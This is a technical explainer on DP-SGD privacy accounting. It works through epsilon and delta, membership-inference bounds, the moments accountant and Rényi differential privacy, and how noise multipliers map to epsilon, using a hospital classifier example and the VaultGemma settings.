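# Stating a privacy guarantee for a model trained with DP-SGD: noise levels, the moments accountant, and training stages without differential privacy

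## What epsilon promises about a trained model

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. It matters in machine learning because a neural network's weights can encode fine details of single training examples, which an attacker can sometimes extract. The standard way to train a network under differential privacy is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent that adds noise during training. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its present form. A model trained this way comes with a guarantee stated as two numbers, epsilon and delta. People usually quote epsilon, and a lower epsilon means more privacy.

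Suppose a hospital trains a text classifier on 60,000 patient notes, one from each patient, using batches of 600 notes, 100 epochs (passes through the data) and a delta of 0.00001. The classifier's input is a word embedding, a table that gives every word a list of numbers. The hospital made that table from the same 60,000 notes by ordinary training, without noise. It now wants to tell its patients that the classifier is differentially private and to state its epsilon.

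### Neighbouring datasets, epsilon and delta

Take the 60,000 notes, and beside them the same notes with one patient's removed. Datasets that differ in a single record are neighbouring datasets. Training involves chance, in the choice of batches and in the noise, so each dataset leads to a whole spread of possible models, some likelier than others. Differential privacy requires the two spreads to be close. A training procedure M satisfies (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

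Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality holds with the two datasets in either order. So adding the patient's note to the data cannot make any outcome, including one that would harm the patient, more than e^epsilon times as likely, apart from the small allowance delta.

This guarantee is narrower than the everyday meaning of "privacy". If the classifier learns that patients on a certain drug usually have a certain disease, an outsider who knows that someone takes the drug can infer that they probably have the disease, and could do so even if that person's note had never been in the data. Near and Darais (2023) warn in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that differential privacy does not prevent such inferences.

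The meaning of epsilon depends on what counts as one record, which is called the privacy unit. It can be a training example, a stretch of text, or everything that came from one person. The hospital has one note per patient, so a guarantee for notes is also a guarantee for patients. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide by Google researchers, shows that for k records, epsilon becomes k × epsilon and delta becomes k × e^(k × epsilon) × delta. If some patients had contributed two notes, an epsilon of 1.26 per note at the hospital's delta would become a much weaker guarantee per patient, with an epsilon of 2.52 and a delta of about 0.00025.

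The meaning of epsilon also depends on how neighbouring datasets differ. Here, one is made from the other by adding or removing a record, while some papers replace one record with another. Removing a record changes a sum of numbers between −1 and 1 by at most 1, but replacing one can change it by up to 2, so the same epsilon is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replacement.

Delta has to be small because the definition allows a program to expose whole records with probability delta. Suppose a program independently publishes each patient's note in full with probability delta, and otherwise publishes nothing. One patient's presence changes the probability of any output by at most delta, so the program satisfies the definition with an epsilon of zero. Over N patients, it exposes delta × N people on average. At delta = 1/N, that is one patient per run, which is clearly not private. Ponomareva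 and colleagues use a similar worst case to recommend a delta far below 1/N, for example 1/N^1.1. For 60,000 notes, 1/N is about 0.0000167 and their suggested value is about 0.0000055. The hospital's 0.00001 lies between the two, but the margin is small, since the program would still publish at least one note in 45% of its runs at that delta.

Unlike that program, DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which gives a finite epsilon for any smaller delta one picks. The guarantee is therefore a curve, and the published pair is one point on it, which makes it hard to compare models by their published pairs. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) points out that a mechanism with epsilon = 8 at delta = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with epsilon = 6 at delta = 10⁻⁵.

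### How DP-SGD earns the guarantee

The simplest private computation is a noisy count. If the hospital counts its diabetic patients, adding or removing one patient changes the answer by at most 1. That maximum change is the sensitivity of the computation. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is sigma times the sensitivity, so that the noise covers the trace of any single person. For one such release, the classical formula sets sigma to √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. At the hospital's delta, an epsilon of 0.5 takes a sigma of about 9.7. (The formula holds only for epsilon below 1.)

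A gradient, the vector that tells the training program which way to move the weights, has no such natural limit. One strange note could produce an enormous gradient, and no finite amount of noise would be sure to hide it. DP-SGD therefore imposes a limit first and adds the noise afterwards. Each update goes as follows:

1. The program samples a batch, including each note independently with probability q, the sampling rate. For the hospital q = 600/60,000 = 0.01, so batches vary in size around 600.
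2. It computes the gradient of the loss separately for every note in the batch, and clips it. If the gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, the program scales it down to length C; shorter gradients stay as they are. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth, and one of length 0.3 passes untouched.
3. It sums the clipped gradients. One note can now change the sum by at most C, which is the sensitivity of this step.
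4. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma × C to every coordinate of the sum. Sigma is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides by the expected batch size and moves the weights a small step against the resulting noisy gradient.

The hospital's 100 epochs take T = 10,000 updates, and an average note is used in 100 of them. Because the noise is proportional to the clipping norm C, epsilon depends only on sigma, q, T and the chosen delta, not on C. The model can still learn because the gradients of 600 notes point partly in the same direction and add up, while the noise does not. With sigma = 4 and C = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 in each coordinate of the sum, four times the most that any one note can contribute in total. Dividing by 600 reduces this standard deviation to less than 0.007.

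Abadi and colleagues work out a nearly identical case. With q = 0.01, sigma = 4, T = 10,000 and delta = 0.00001, their moments accountant, which adds up the privacy loss from many noisy steps, gives an epsilon of about 1.26.

Any further use of a private output that does not use the data again is called post-processing, and it cannot raise epsilon. The guarantee for the noisy gradients therefore also covers the weights and every prediction made from them, however many queries an outsider sends. It does not extend to anything computed from the data before the noise was added, so the classifier's epsilon does not cover the hospital's embedding of the notes.

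Abadi and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who knows the whole training procedure, holds the model's parameters, and may control some or even all of the training data apart from the one record under protection. The accounting also treats the noisy gradient of every step as published, whereas a hospital would normally release only the final model or its predictions. DP-SGD offers no protection against a thief who copies the original notes from the hospital's server.

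### Epsilon as a limit on membership inference

Epsilon is easier to interpret in terms of a specific attack, such as membership inference, where the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) considers the hardest case for the defender, in which the attacker knows every other record, sees the output, and must decide whether the target record was included.

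Let S be the set of models on which the attacker answers "yes, this patient's note was in". If the note was in, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the same probability is the false-positive rate. Put both into the definition and it reads

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Applying the definition to the "no" answers gives a second upper limit on the true-positive rate, 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate − δ). *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) shows that requiring both limits to hold for every test and every pair of neighbours is equivalent to the definition.

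The table shows the limits at the hospital's delta. The last column is the highest precision an attacker can reach. Precision here means the share of "yes" answers that are right when members and non-members are equally common. Kulynych and Honkela give this maximum as e^ε / (e^ε + 1), ignoring delta.

| Epsilon | Factor e^ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest true-positive rate at 0.01% false positives | Highest precision |
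|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.028% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.075% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 29.8% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 485 million | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At epsilon = 1, an attacker who wrongly names 1% of outsiders can do only slightly better than random guessing at recognising patients in the training set. At epsilon = 8, the formula restricts almost only attackers who accept very few false alarms. At epsilon = 20, it restricts practically nothing, because an attack could recognise virtually every patient in the training set, wrongly name one outsider in 485 million, and still be compatible with the guarantee.

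A model with an epsilon of 20 does not necessarily leak, because epsilon is an upper bound. A large value means that the analysis has proved little, and what real attacks extract has to be measured separately. Sometimes the analysis has proved more than the published pair of epsilon and delta conveys. The US Census Bureau reported epsilon = 19.61, at delta = 10⁻¹⁰, for the redistricting data from the 2020 census. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) examined the guarantee from which the Bureau derived that pair. They found that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it limits an attacker as tightly as a pure epsilon (one with delta = 0) of 4.25 would. This caps the true-positive rate at about 70%, whereas the published pair allows nearly 100%.

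The same thing happens with DP-SGD. For one image classifier, Gomez and colleagues compute that an attack with 10% false positives can have a true-positive rate of at most 61%. From the single (epsilon, delta) pair at delta = 10⁻⁵, a reader could conclude only that the rate is below 99.95%. Anyone who knows sigma, q and T can recompute the whole curve and get the 61% bound, so the hospital has good reason to publish all three next to its epsilon.

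### Which values count as strong

Convention, not a theorem, determines when epsilon is too large. The most cited convention for machine learning is the set of tiers in *How to DP-fy ML*. The paper calls epsilon ≤ 1 a strong formal guarantee and epsilon ≤ 10 a reasonable one for many applications. Above 10, it describes the formal protection as weak to nonexistent and calls for other evidence, such as attacks run against the model, before release. The tiers apply when the privacy unit is a person or each person contributes at most one example. Neighbouring datasets must also differ by adding, removing or blanking out a record. The hospital meets these conditions.

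The strong tier is justified by the definition itself, since a factor of 2.7 or less is a small change in anyone's odds. The case for an epsilon of 10 is mostly practical. Ponomareva and colleagues describe it as an "undocumented but still widely used" goal, near which complex models keep acceptable accuracy. Deployed models have similar values; Google's Spanish next-word prediction model for its Gboard keyboard had an epsilon of 8.9. Smaller values reduce accuracy. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) reports that even at epsilon = 8, the best private image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark reached 39.2% accuracy, against around 90% without privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues concede that the factor of 22,026 at epsilon = 10 looks dubious as a privacy guarantee. They argue that the accounting is pessimistic, because it assumes that every intermediate step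 is public, and that better methods will bring the numbers down. That may well prove right for many models, but the hospital can only state the epsilon it can prove now.

Other specialists set lower limits. Of the experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), five regarded an epsilon of 4 or less as common or ideal, while two accepted values up to 10. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) raises the concern that, because choices of epsilon are so varied and seemingly arbitrary, organisations may use the label "differentially private" to imply protection that a large epsilon does not deliver.

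NIST has avoided setting a firm limit on epsilon. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais wrote that epsilon ≤ 1 provides strong real-world privacy in most cases, by current consensus, and that the situation is less clear between 1 and 20, the range many deployments use. They listed large values as a "privacy hazard" and the choice of epsilon as an open research question. The final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) replaced the draft in March 2025. Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a vendor's summary and so a weak source, reports that the final text warns about values above roughly 10, especially for people whose data are unusual, and treats the person as the safest privacy unit. In NIST's announcement of the final version, co-author Gary Howarth said that there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness, and that each application has to decide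 this anew.

Cyffers goes further and argues that the difficulty lies in privacy risk itself, which depends on context however one measures it. Cyffers illustrates this with randomized response, a survey technique from 1965 in which people flip coins to decide whether to answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully. If each person's true answer is reported 75% of the time, epsilon is log 3, about 1.1. If people instead choose among 3,790 emoji and the true one is still reported 75% of the time, epsilon rises to about 9.3, which most readers would call a weak guarantee. The emoji survey does reveal more, because a random guess would almost never hit the right emoji, but whether it harms anyone depends on what the emoji disclose.

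Patient notes call for caution because mere presence in the training set can be sensitive, for instance if the hospital trained the classifier only on notes from an oncology ward. Membership inference tests for exactly this presence. An epsilon of 1.26 for the classifier's own training would fall just outside the strong tier. The corresponding factor is about 3.5, so an attacker who tolerates 1% false alarms could correctly identify at most about 3.5% of the patients whose notes were in the data.

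## Computing epsilon with the moments accountant

A short hand calculation gives the hospital's epsilon of 1.26. Each noisy update reveals a random amount of information about any one patient. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues bounds a statistic of that amount for a single update, adds the bounds over all 10,000 updates, and converts the total into an epsilon for the chosen delta.

### The privacy loss is a random quantity

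Let D be the 60,000 notes and D′ the same notes without one particular patient's. Suppose that training on D produces the output o. The privacy loss at o is

c(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] )

For continuous outputs, such as noisy gradients, probability densities replace the probabilities. A loss of 0 means the output gives no evidence about whether the note was in the data. A loss of 1 means the output was e (about 2.7) times as likely with the note as without it.

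The loss is random because the output contains random noise. Suppose that, if the patient's note is in the data, its gradient is certain to be included in a given noisy sum, at its full clipped length C. Let z be the component of the output along that gradient, in units of C, after subtracting the other notes' contribution. Then z is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its mean is 1 if the note is in the data and 0 if it is not. The loss at z is (2z − 1) / (2σ²). With σ = 4 and the note in the data, the loss has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so in most runs an observer would learn little about whether the note was included.

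But a normal distribution has no upper bound, so neither does the loss. Gaussian noise therefore cannot give a guarantee with a delta of zero, whatever the epsilon. Delta has to account for the rare runs in which the loss is high.

### Why log moments add up over the steps

Over 10,000 updates the losses add, and high and low ones partly cancel. An accounting rule that knows only an epsilon and a delta for each update has thrown away most of the information about how far they cancel. The moments accountant keeps more of it, in the form of the log moment

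α(λ) = ln E[ exp(λ × c(o)) ]

Here E is the average over outputs o of training on D, and λ is a positive number chosen by the person doing the accounting. A larger λ gives rare high losses more weight in the average. For the result to be a guarantee, α(λ) must be the largest value that any pair of neighbouring datasets can produce, in either order.

Adding the log moments of successive updates takes some care because the updates are not independent. The gradients at step 500 depend on the weights that the first 499 noisy updates produced. However, the probability of a sequence of outputs is still the product of each output's probability given the outputs before it. The privacy loss of the sequence is therefore the sum of the privacy losses of its steps, and exp(λ × total privacy loss) is a product with one factor per step.

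We can average that product one step at a time, starting with the last. The last factor averages to at most exp(α(λ)) for that step, whatever the earlier outputs were, provided that the step's log moment is also a maximum over all possible earlier outputs. This bound is a constant, so we can take it out of the average and repeat the argument for each earlier step. After taking logarithms, the log moment of the whole run is at most the sum of the log moments of its steps. If every step has the same bound α(λ), this sum is at most T × α(λ).

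### From the total to epsilon and delta

The conversion uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average. Applied to exp(λ × c), it gives

Pr[c ≥ ε] = Pr[e^(λc) ≥ e^(λε)] ≤ E[e^(λc)] / e^(λε) = exp(α(λ) − λε)

That single line is nearly the whole proof. The outputs whose loss is epsilon or more have, together, at most this probability. Every other output is less than e^epsilon times as likely on D as on D′. So for any set S, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is at most e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] plus the probability of the high-loss outputs, which is the definition of differential privacy with

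δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε)

The minimum is allowed because the inequality holds for every lambda, and one may use whichever gives the best result. Someone who has fixed delta, like the hospital, turns the formula round:

ε = min over λ of (α(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

The term ln(1/δ)/λ shrinks as λ grows, but α(λ) grows roughly with the square of λ, so the best λ is neither very small nor very large.

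### One step of DP-SGD

We still need α(λ) for one update. The classifier may have millions of weights, so a noisy gradient may have millions of coordinates. But suppose the attacker knows which of the other notes are in the batch. This can only help the attacker, and it leaves the patient's own clipped gradient as the only unknown. That gradient points in a single direction. The noise is equally strong in all directions, so the other directions reveal nothing about the patient, and α(λ) can be computed in one dimension.

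A gradient shorter than C is harder to detect than one of length C, so the accounting can assume the full length. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019) proves this. Epsilon therefore does not depend on the size of the model.

In units of C, the comparison is now between two distributions on a line:

- without the patient's note, μ₀ = N(0, σ²), a normal distribution centred at 0;
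- with it, μ = (1 − q) × N(0, σ²) + q × N(1, σ²), because the note enters the batch with probability q and shifts the centre by 1 only then.

Sampling makes the loss much smaller. At z = 4.5 and sigma = 4, a batch that was certain to contain the note would give a loss of 0.25. With q = 0.01, the loss at the same z is ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e^0.25), or about 0.0028, because the attacker has to allow for the 99% chance that the note was not in the batch.

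The guarantee must hold for both adding and removing a record, so there are two log moments to compute, one with μ as the true distribution and one with μ₀. Abadi and colleagues computed both by numerical integration and took the larger. Mironov and colleagues later proved that the one with μ as the true distribution is always the larger, so there is no need to compute the other.

For whole-number lambda the integral has an exact answer. The average of (μ/μ₀)^λ under μ equals the average of (μ/μ₀)^(λ+1) under μ₀. Expanding that power with the binomial theorem leaves averages of (μ₁/μ₀)^k, where μ₁ = N(1, σ²), and each of these equals exp(k(k−1)/(2σ²)). Hence

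α(λ) = ln Σ (λ+1 choose k) × (1−q)^(λ+1−k) × q^k × exp( k(k−1) / (2σ²) ), summed over k from 0 to λ+1

A spreadsheet can evaluate this. To see what drives it, write μ/μ₀ as 1 + q(r − 1), with r = μ₁/μ₀, and expand in powers of q instead. The term in q contains the average of r − 1 under μ₀, which is zero because μ₁ is a probability distribution and its density integrates to 1. The term in q² contains the average of (r − 1)², which is e^(1/σ²) − 1. So the leading term is

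α(λ) ≈ q² × λ(λ+1)/2 × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)

Sampling reduces the privacy loss so much because the linear term is missing. If a record enters one batch in a hundred, each step adds about a ten-thousandth of the privacy loss it would add if the record entered every batch, rather than a hundredth.

### The hospital's epsilon by hand

The hospital has q = 0.01, sigma = 4, T = 10,000 and delta = 0.00001. Three numbers are needed:

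- q² × T = 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1
- e^(1/16) − 1 = 0.0645
- ln(1/δ) = 11.51

The leading term for the whole run is therefore 0.0645 × λ(λ+1)/2, or 0.03225 × λ(λ+1). Dividing by lambda as the conversion formula requires gives

ε ≈ 0.03225 × (λ + 1) + 11.51/λ

| λ | Share from the log moment | Share from delta | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.51 |
| 19 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
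| 30 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.38 |

The minimum is about 1.25, at lambda = 19. The hospital should not publish this figure, because the approximation leaves out positive terms and is therefore too low. At lambda = 19, the full binomial sum gives a total log moment of 12.40, compared with 12.25 from the leading term alone. Epsilon is then (12.40 + 11.51)/19 = 1.259, which rounds to the 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues report.

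For the same run, they report an epsilon of 9.34 from the strong composition theorem, the best general rule available at the time for adding up many private steps. By the conventions for judging epsilon, 9.34 is only just within the range that some specialists accept. The noise and the model are the same for both values, which differ only because the moments accountant's proof uses more of what is known about the noise.

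The gap widens with longer training. At 400 epochs, the paper gives an epsilon of 2.55 with the moments accountant and 24.22 with strong composition. The binomial sum at whole-number lambda gives 2.58 instead of 2.55, probably because of details in the original computation. Quadrupling the number of epochs roughly doubles the moments accountant's epsilon, because the spread of the total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of steps.

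Delta has little effect on epsilon here. Tightening delta to 1/N^1.1 raises the ln(1/delta) term from 11.51 to 12.10 and epsilon from 1.26 to 1.29, an increase the hospital could easily accept.

The 2016 paper's epsilon of 1.26 comes from numerical integration, so readers can go wrong if they try to reproduce it with the formula the paper also prints for the log moment of one step. That formula is q²λ(λ+1) / ((1−q)σ²), plus a remainder that the paper does not spell out. Without the remainder, it gives the hospital an epsilon of about 1.77, at lambda = 14. The formula is looser than the leading term by a factor of nearly 2 because the proof replaces (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2 with 1/σ². This replacement is safe for any sigma of 1 or more, but it is loose at sigma = 4, where the two values are 0.032 and 0.0625.

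Even 1.26 is somewhat higher than necessary, because Markov's inequality is not tight. Over the 10,000 steps, the total privacy loss is roughly normal, with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A loss above 1.26 is nearly five standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about one in a million, whereas the hospital allowed one in 100,000. Numerical accountants avoid this overestimate by computing the distribution of the total loss almost exactly. The difference can be large. For one setting with sigma = 0.7 and 1,000 steps, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) gives an upper bound of 0.61 with a numerical accountant and 1.64 with the modern form of the moments method.

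### What Theorem 1 can and cannot be used for

The best-known formula in the 2016 paper is its Theorem 1, and many later papers quote it as the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD. In the notation used here, there exist constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for any ε < c₁q²T and any δ > 0, DP-SGD is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if

σ ≥ c₂ × q × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / ε

According to the theorem, the required noise is proportional to the sampling rate and the square root of the number of steps, and inversely proportional to epsilon. This scaling is enough for theoretical work. For instance, *Improving Differentially Private SGD via Randomly Sparsified Gradients* (2021) uses the formula in a bound on convergence speed and leaves the unknown constants as symbols. Its conclusion is about which way the bound moves, which does not depend on the constants' values.

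The theorem's inequality is not enough to state a guarantee, because the theorem does not give c₁ or c₂. If the hospital solved the inequality for epsilon, it would get 0.85 with c₂ = 1 and 1.70 with c₂ = 2. The first figure would put the classifier in the strong tier, but it depends on a guess about c₂, and the accountant does not support it. For the same reason, a user cannot use the inequality to pick sigma for a target epsilon.

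The condition ε < c₁q²T is another obstacle, and easier to overlook. For the hospital, q²T is exactly 1, so the theorem covers an epsilon of 1.26 only if c₁ is larger than 1.26, which the theorem does not establish. The condition is needed because the proof bounds the log moment only for lambda up to σ² × ln(1/(qσ)), about 51 for the hospital. A large target epsilon goes with little noise, which makes this range too short to include the lambda the proof needs, so the formula may be false when the condition is not met.

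Finding constants c₁ and c₂ that fit a given case requires running the accountant, which already gives epsilon, so the constants are no help in computing it. *On Connecting Stochastic Gradient MCMC and Differential Privacy* (2017) refers readers to the accountant's code for finding the constants and remarks that they are easy to calculate once epsilon is known.

*Bringing Differential Private SGD to Practice* (van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) is one attempt to supply a version with explicit numbers. Its formula, σ = √(2(ε + ln(1/δ))/ε), is meant to let people choose the noise before training, without running an accountant. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, T, but it requires epsilon to be below 0.5 and T to be at least about 2 × (number of epochs)² / ε. With 100 epochs and an epsilon just under 0.5, that means at least 40,000 steps. The hospital takes 10,000, so the formula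 doesn't cover its run and it still has to compute the sum.

### The same bookkeeping as Rényi differential privacy

Current software rarely mentions log moments. It usually reports "RDP", for Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed as a privacy definition in its own right. It rests on the Rényi divergence, an older measure from information theory of how far apart two distributions P and Q are. For an order a above 1,

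D_a(P‖Q) = 1/(a − 1) × ln E[ (P(x)/Q(x))^a ], with x drawn from Q

A procedure satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order a with parameter ε_a if this divergence is at most ε_a for all neighbouring datasets. (Mironov writes the order as alpha, but that letter already stands for the log moment here.)

The average inside the formula is the same one that the moments accountant uses. With a = λ + 1, the log moment is exactly lambda times the Rényi divergence, α(λ) = λ × D_(λ+1). The rules carry over accordingly:

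- The parameters of successive steps add at each order, also when later steps depend on earlier outputs.
- A parameter ε_a at order a implies (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy with ε = ε_a + ln(1/δ)/(a − 1), for any delta.

In the new terms, the best order for the hospital's calculation is 20. At that order, one update has a parameter of about 0.0000653, and 10,000 updates have 0.653. Adding 11.51/19 = 0.606 gives an epsilon of 1.259, as before. The hospital's software may print this order beside the epsilon as "optimal order: 20".

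In the restated form, the parameter at order a for Gaussian noise without sampling is a/(2σ²), so n such steps are equivalent to one step with sigma divided by √n. If every note were in every batch, the hospital's 10,000 steps at sigma = 4 would be equivalent to one step at sigma = 0.04, and the parameter at order 20 would be 6,250. Sampling at 1% reduces it to 0.653, which is close to the 10,000-fold reduction predicted by the q² in the leading term. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) identifies the problem that motivated the definition as random sampling interleaved with many steps.

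Rényi differential privacy is also stricter than a guarantee with a single pair of epsilon and delta. The program that publishes each note with probability delta meets the usual definition but fails Mironov's at every order, because it can produce an output that is impossible without the note in the data, which makes the divergence infinite. A finite Rényi parameter rules out such outputs. The conversion to epsilon and delta discards this information, and Mironov calls it "necessarily lossy". *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* shows how much the whole calculation can lose at one setting. Part of the loss comes from the conversion rule, which *A Better Bound Gives a Hundred Rounds* (2020) tightens for the same accumulated moments.

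Simple formulas still give a looser bound than the sum. Mironov and colleagues prove that, under conditions the hospital meets, one step has a parameter of at most 2q²a/σ² at order a. This bound is tight up to a small constant factor and is useful in theoretical work, but it converts to an epsilon of about 2.5 for the hospital, twice what the same paper's exact procedure gives. The exact procedure also handles orders that are not whole numbers, and the paper's code for it is public, so the hospital needs to supply only q, sigma, T and delta.

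## Which noise multipliers give a meaningful epsilon

The hospital needs a sigma of about 5 to bring epsilon down to 1, and about 0.9 to keep it below 10. These values hold only for the hospital's training plan (q = 0.01, T = 10,000, delta = 0.00001), which the table keeps fixed while varying sigma. Each epsilon comes from the binomial sum at whole-number lambda, and the two "share" columns split it into the parts due to the log moment and to ln(1/δ)/λ.

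| Sigma | Best λ | Share from the log moment | Share from delta | Epsilon | Epsilon by the smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 2.74 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.63 | 3.84 | 7.47 | 5.30 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 18.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53.5 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 11.6 |

The smooth rule in the last column is an approximation that Ponomareva and colleagues give for how epsilon responds to the settings:

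ε ≈ A × q√T/σ + B × q²T/σ²

A and B are nearly constant. For large σ, their values come from the leading term of the log moment. Replacing e^(1/σ²) − 1 with 1/σ² in that term and minimising over λ gives A = √(2 ln(1/δ)), which is 4.8 for the hospital, and B = 1/2.

When sigma is at least 2, the rule is within 8% of the sum, and halving the noise roughly doubles epsilon. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, propose treating the privacy cost as a function of q²T/(2σ²) alone for sigma > 2, a heuristic based on their experiments. The rule fails badly when sigma is below 1. Reducing sigma from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the hospital's epsilon by nearly nine.

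Including fractional lambdas, or using a numerical accountant, will lower the epsilons in the last rows, but not enough to make them meaningful. At sigma = 0.5, the hospital's total privacy loss has a mean of about 13.5 and a standard deviation of about 6, so even an exact accountant would give an epsilon well above 10.

The accuracy lost at the settings in the upper rows depends on the task. Abadi and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST set of handwritten digits with the same numbers as the hospital, 60,000 training examples and batches of 600. It reached 98.3% accuracy without privacy. With sigma at 2, 4 and 10, it reached 97%, 95% and 90%, at epsilons of 8, 2 and 0.5. Classifying digits is an easy task, and a model trained on patient notes would probably lose more accuracy.

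### Why epsilon explodes below a sigma of 1

Part of the rapid growth as sigma falls comes from the factor e^(1/σ²) − 1, which multiplies the leading term. The factor is 0.0645 at sigma = 4, 1.72 at sigma = 1 and 53.6 at sigma = 0.5. If it were simply 1/σ², it would be 4 at sigma = 0.5.

The rest comes from the higher moments. The accountant wants a large lambda to shrink the delta share of epsilon. But the last term of the binomial sum is

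q^(λ+1) × exp( λ(λ+1) / (2σ²) )

The first factor makes it small, but the second makes it large once lambda exceeds 2σ² × ln(1/q). With q = 0.01, that limit is about 147 at sigma = 4, far above the 19 that the hospital needs. The limit falls to 9.2 at sigma = 1 and 2.3 at sigma = 0.5.

Past the limit on lambda, the log moment is too large to be useful. At sigma = 1, the log moment of the hospital's whole run rises from 10.9 at lambda = 3 to about 44,000 at lambda = 10. At sigma = 0.5, it rises from 53 at lambda = 1 to 1,644 at lambda = 2. The accountant therefore has to use lambda = 1, where the delta term alone adds 11.5 to epsilon.

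The closed-form bound from Mironov and colleagues has the same two pieces. They split the integral at a point z₀. The part below z₀ gives a term in q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1). The part above z₀, where the output looks as though the record was in the batch, gives a term with the factor exp((a² − a)/(2σ²)) at order a. This second term stays small only at low orders.

Because epsilon changes steeply with sigma at low noise levels, a little extra noise allows many more updates at the same epsilon. *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (2024) reports that, at a fixed epsilon of 8, raising sigma from 0.48 to 0.728 allowed 100 times more updates with small batches and up to 100,000 times more with very large ones.

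People sometimes quote "sigma must be at least 1" as if it were a privacy requirement. It comes from the appendix lemma behind the formula that the 2016 paper prints for the log moment of one step. The lemma has three conditions:

- σ ≥ 1
- q < 1/(16σ)
- λ is a whole number no larger than σ² × ln(1/(qσ))

The proof needs these conditions, but they are a poor guide to whether the resulting epsilon is good. At q = 0.01, the second condition fails for any sigma of 6.25 or more, so the lemma does not cover sigma = 10, which gives the best epsilon in the table. The binomial sum does not require any of the three conditions.

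Ignoring the first condition is a mistake, though. With sigma = 0.5, the lemma's formula without the remainder gives an epsilon of 17.9 for the hospital, while the sum gives 65. The 17.9 is false as a guarantee because the privacy loss would exceed it in a sizeable share of runs, and the hospital allowed only one run in 100,000.

### The same sigma under other training plans

The sigma below which epsilon rises sharply depends on q, T and delta. Suppose the hospital keeps its 60,000 notes, its delta and a sigma of 1, and changes only the batch size and the number of epochs.

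| Batch size | Sampling rate q | Epochs | Updates T | Epsilon at sigma = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.08 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 100 | 100,000 | 2.11 |
| 600 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.54 |
| 600 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 7.47 |
| 6,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 28.5 |

The same noise multiplier can therefore give anything from a nearly strong guarantee to an almost empty one. Readers can learn almost nothing about privacy from sigma without the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. At a fixed sigma, a smaller batch lowers epsilon but makes the gradients noisier, because the noise in the batch average is proportional to sigma divided by the batch size. A batch of 60 has ten times as much of this noise as a batch of 600.

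### VaultGemma: an epsilon of 2 with a sigma of 0.61

The most striking low-noise guarantee so far belongs to VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, reports these settings:

- noise multiplier: 0.6143
- expected batch size: 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens (word pieces)
- updates: 100,000
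- guarantee: epsilon ≤ 2.0 at delta ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰

In the hospital's plan, the same sigma would give an epsilon of about 25.

The difference comes from the size of the dataset. It contains 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so even a batch of half a million sequences gives a sampling rate of about 0.00004. On average, each sequence appears in about four of the 100,000 batches.

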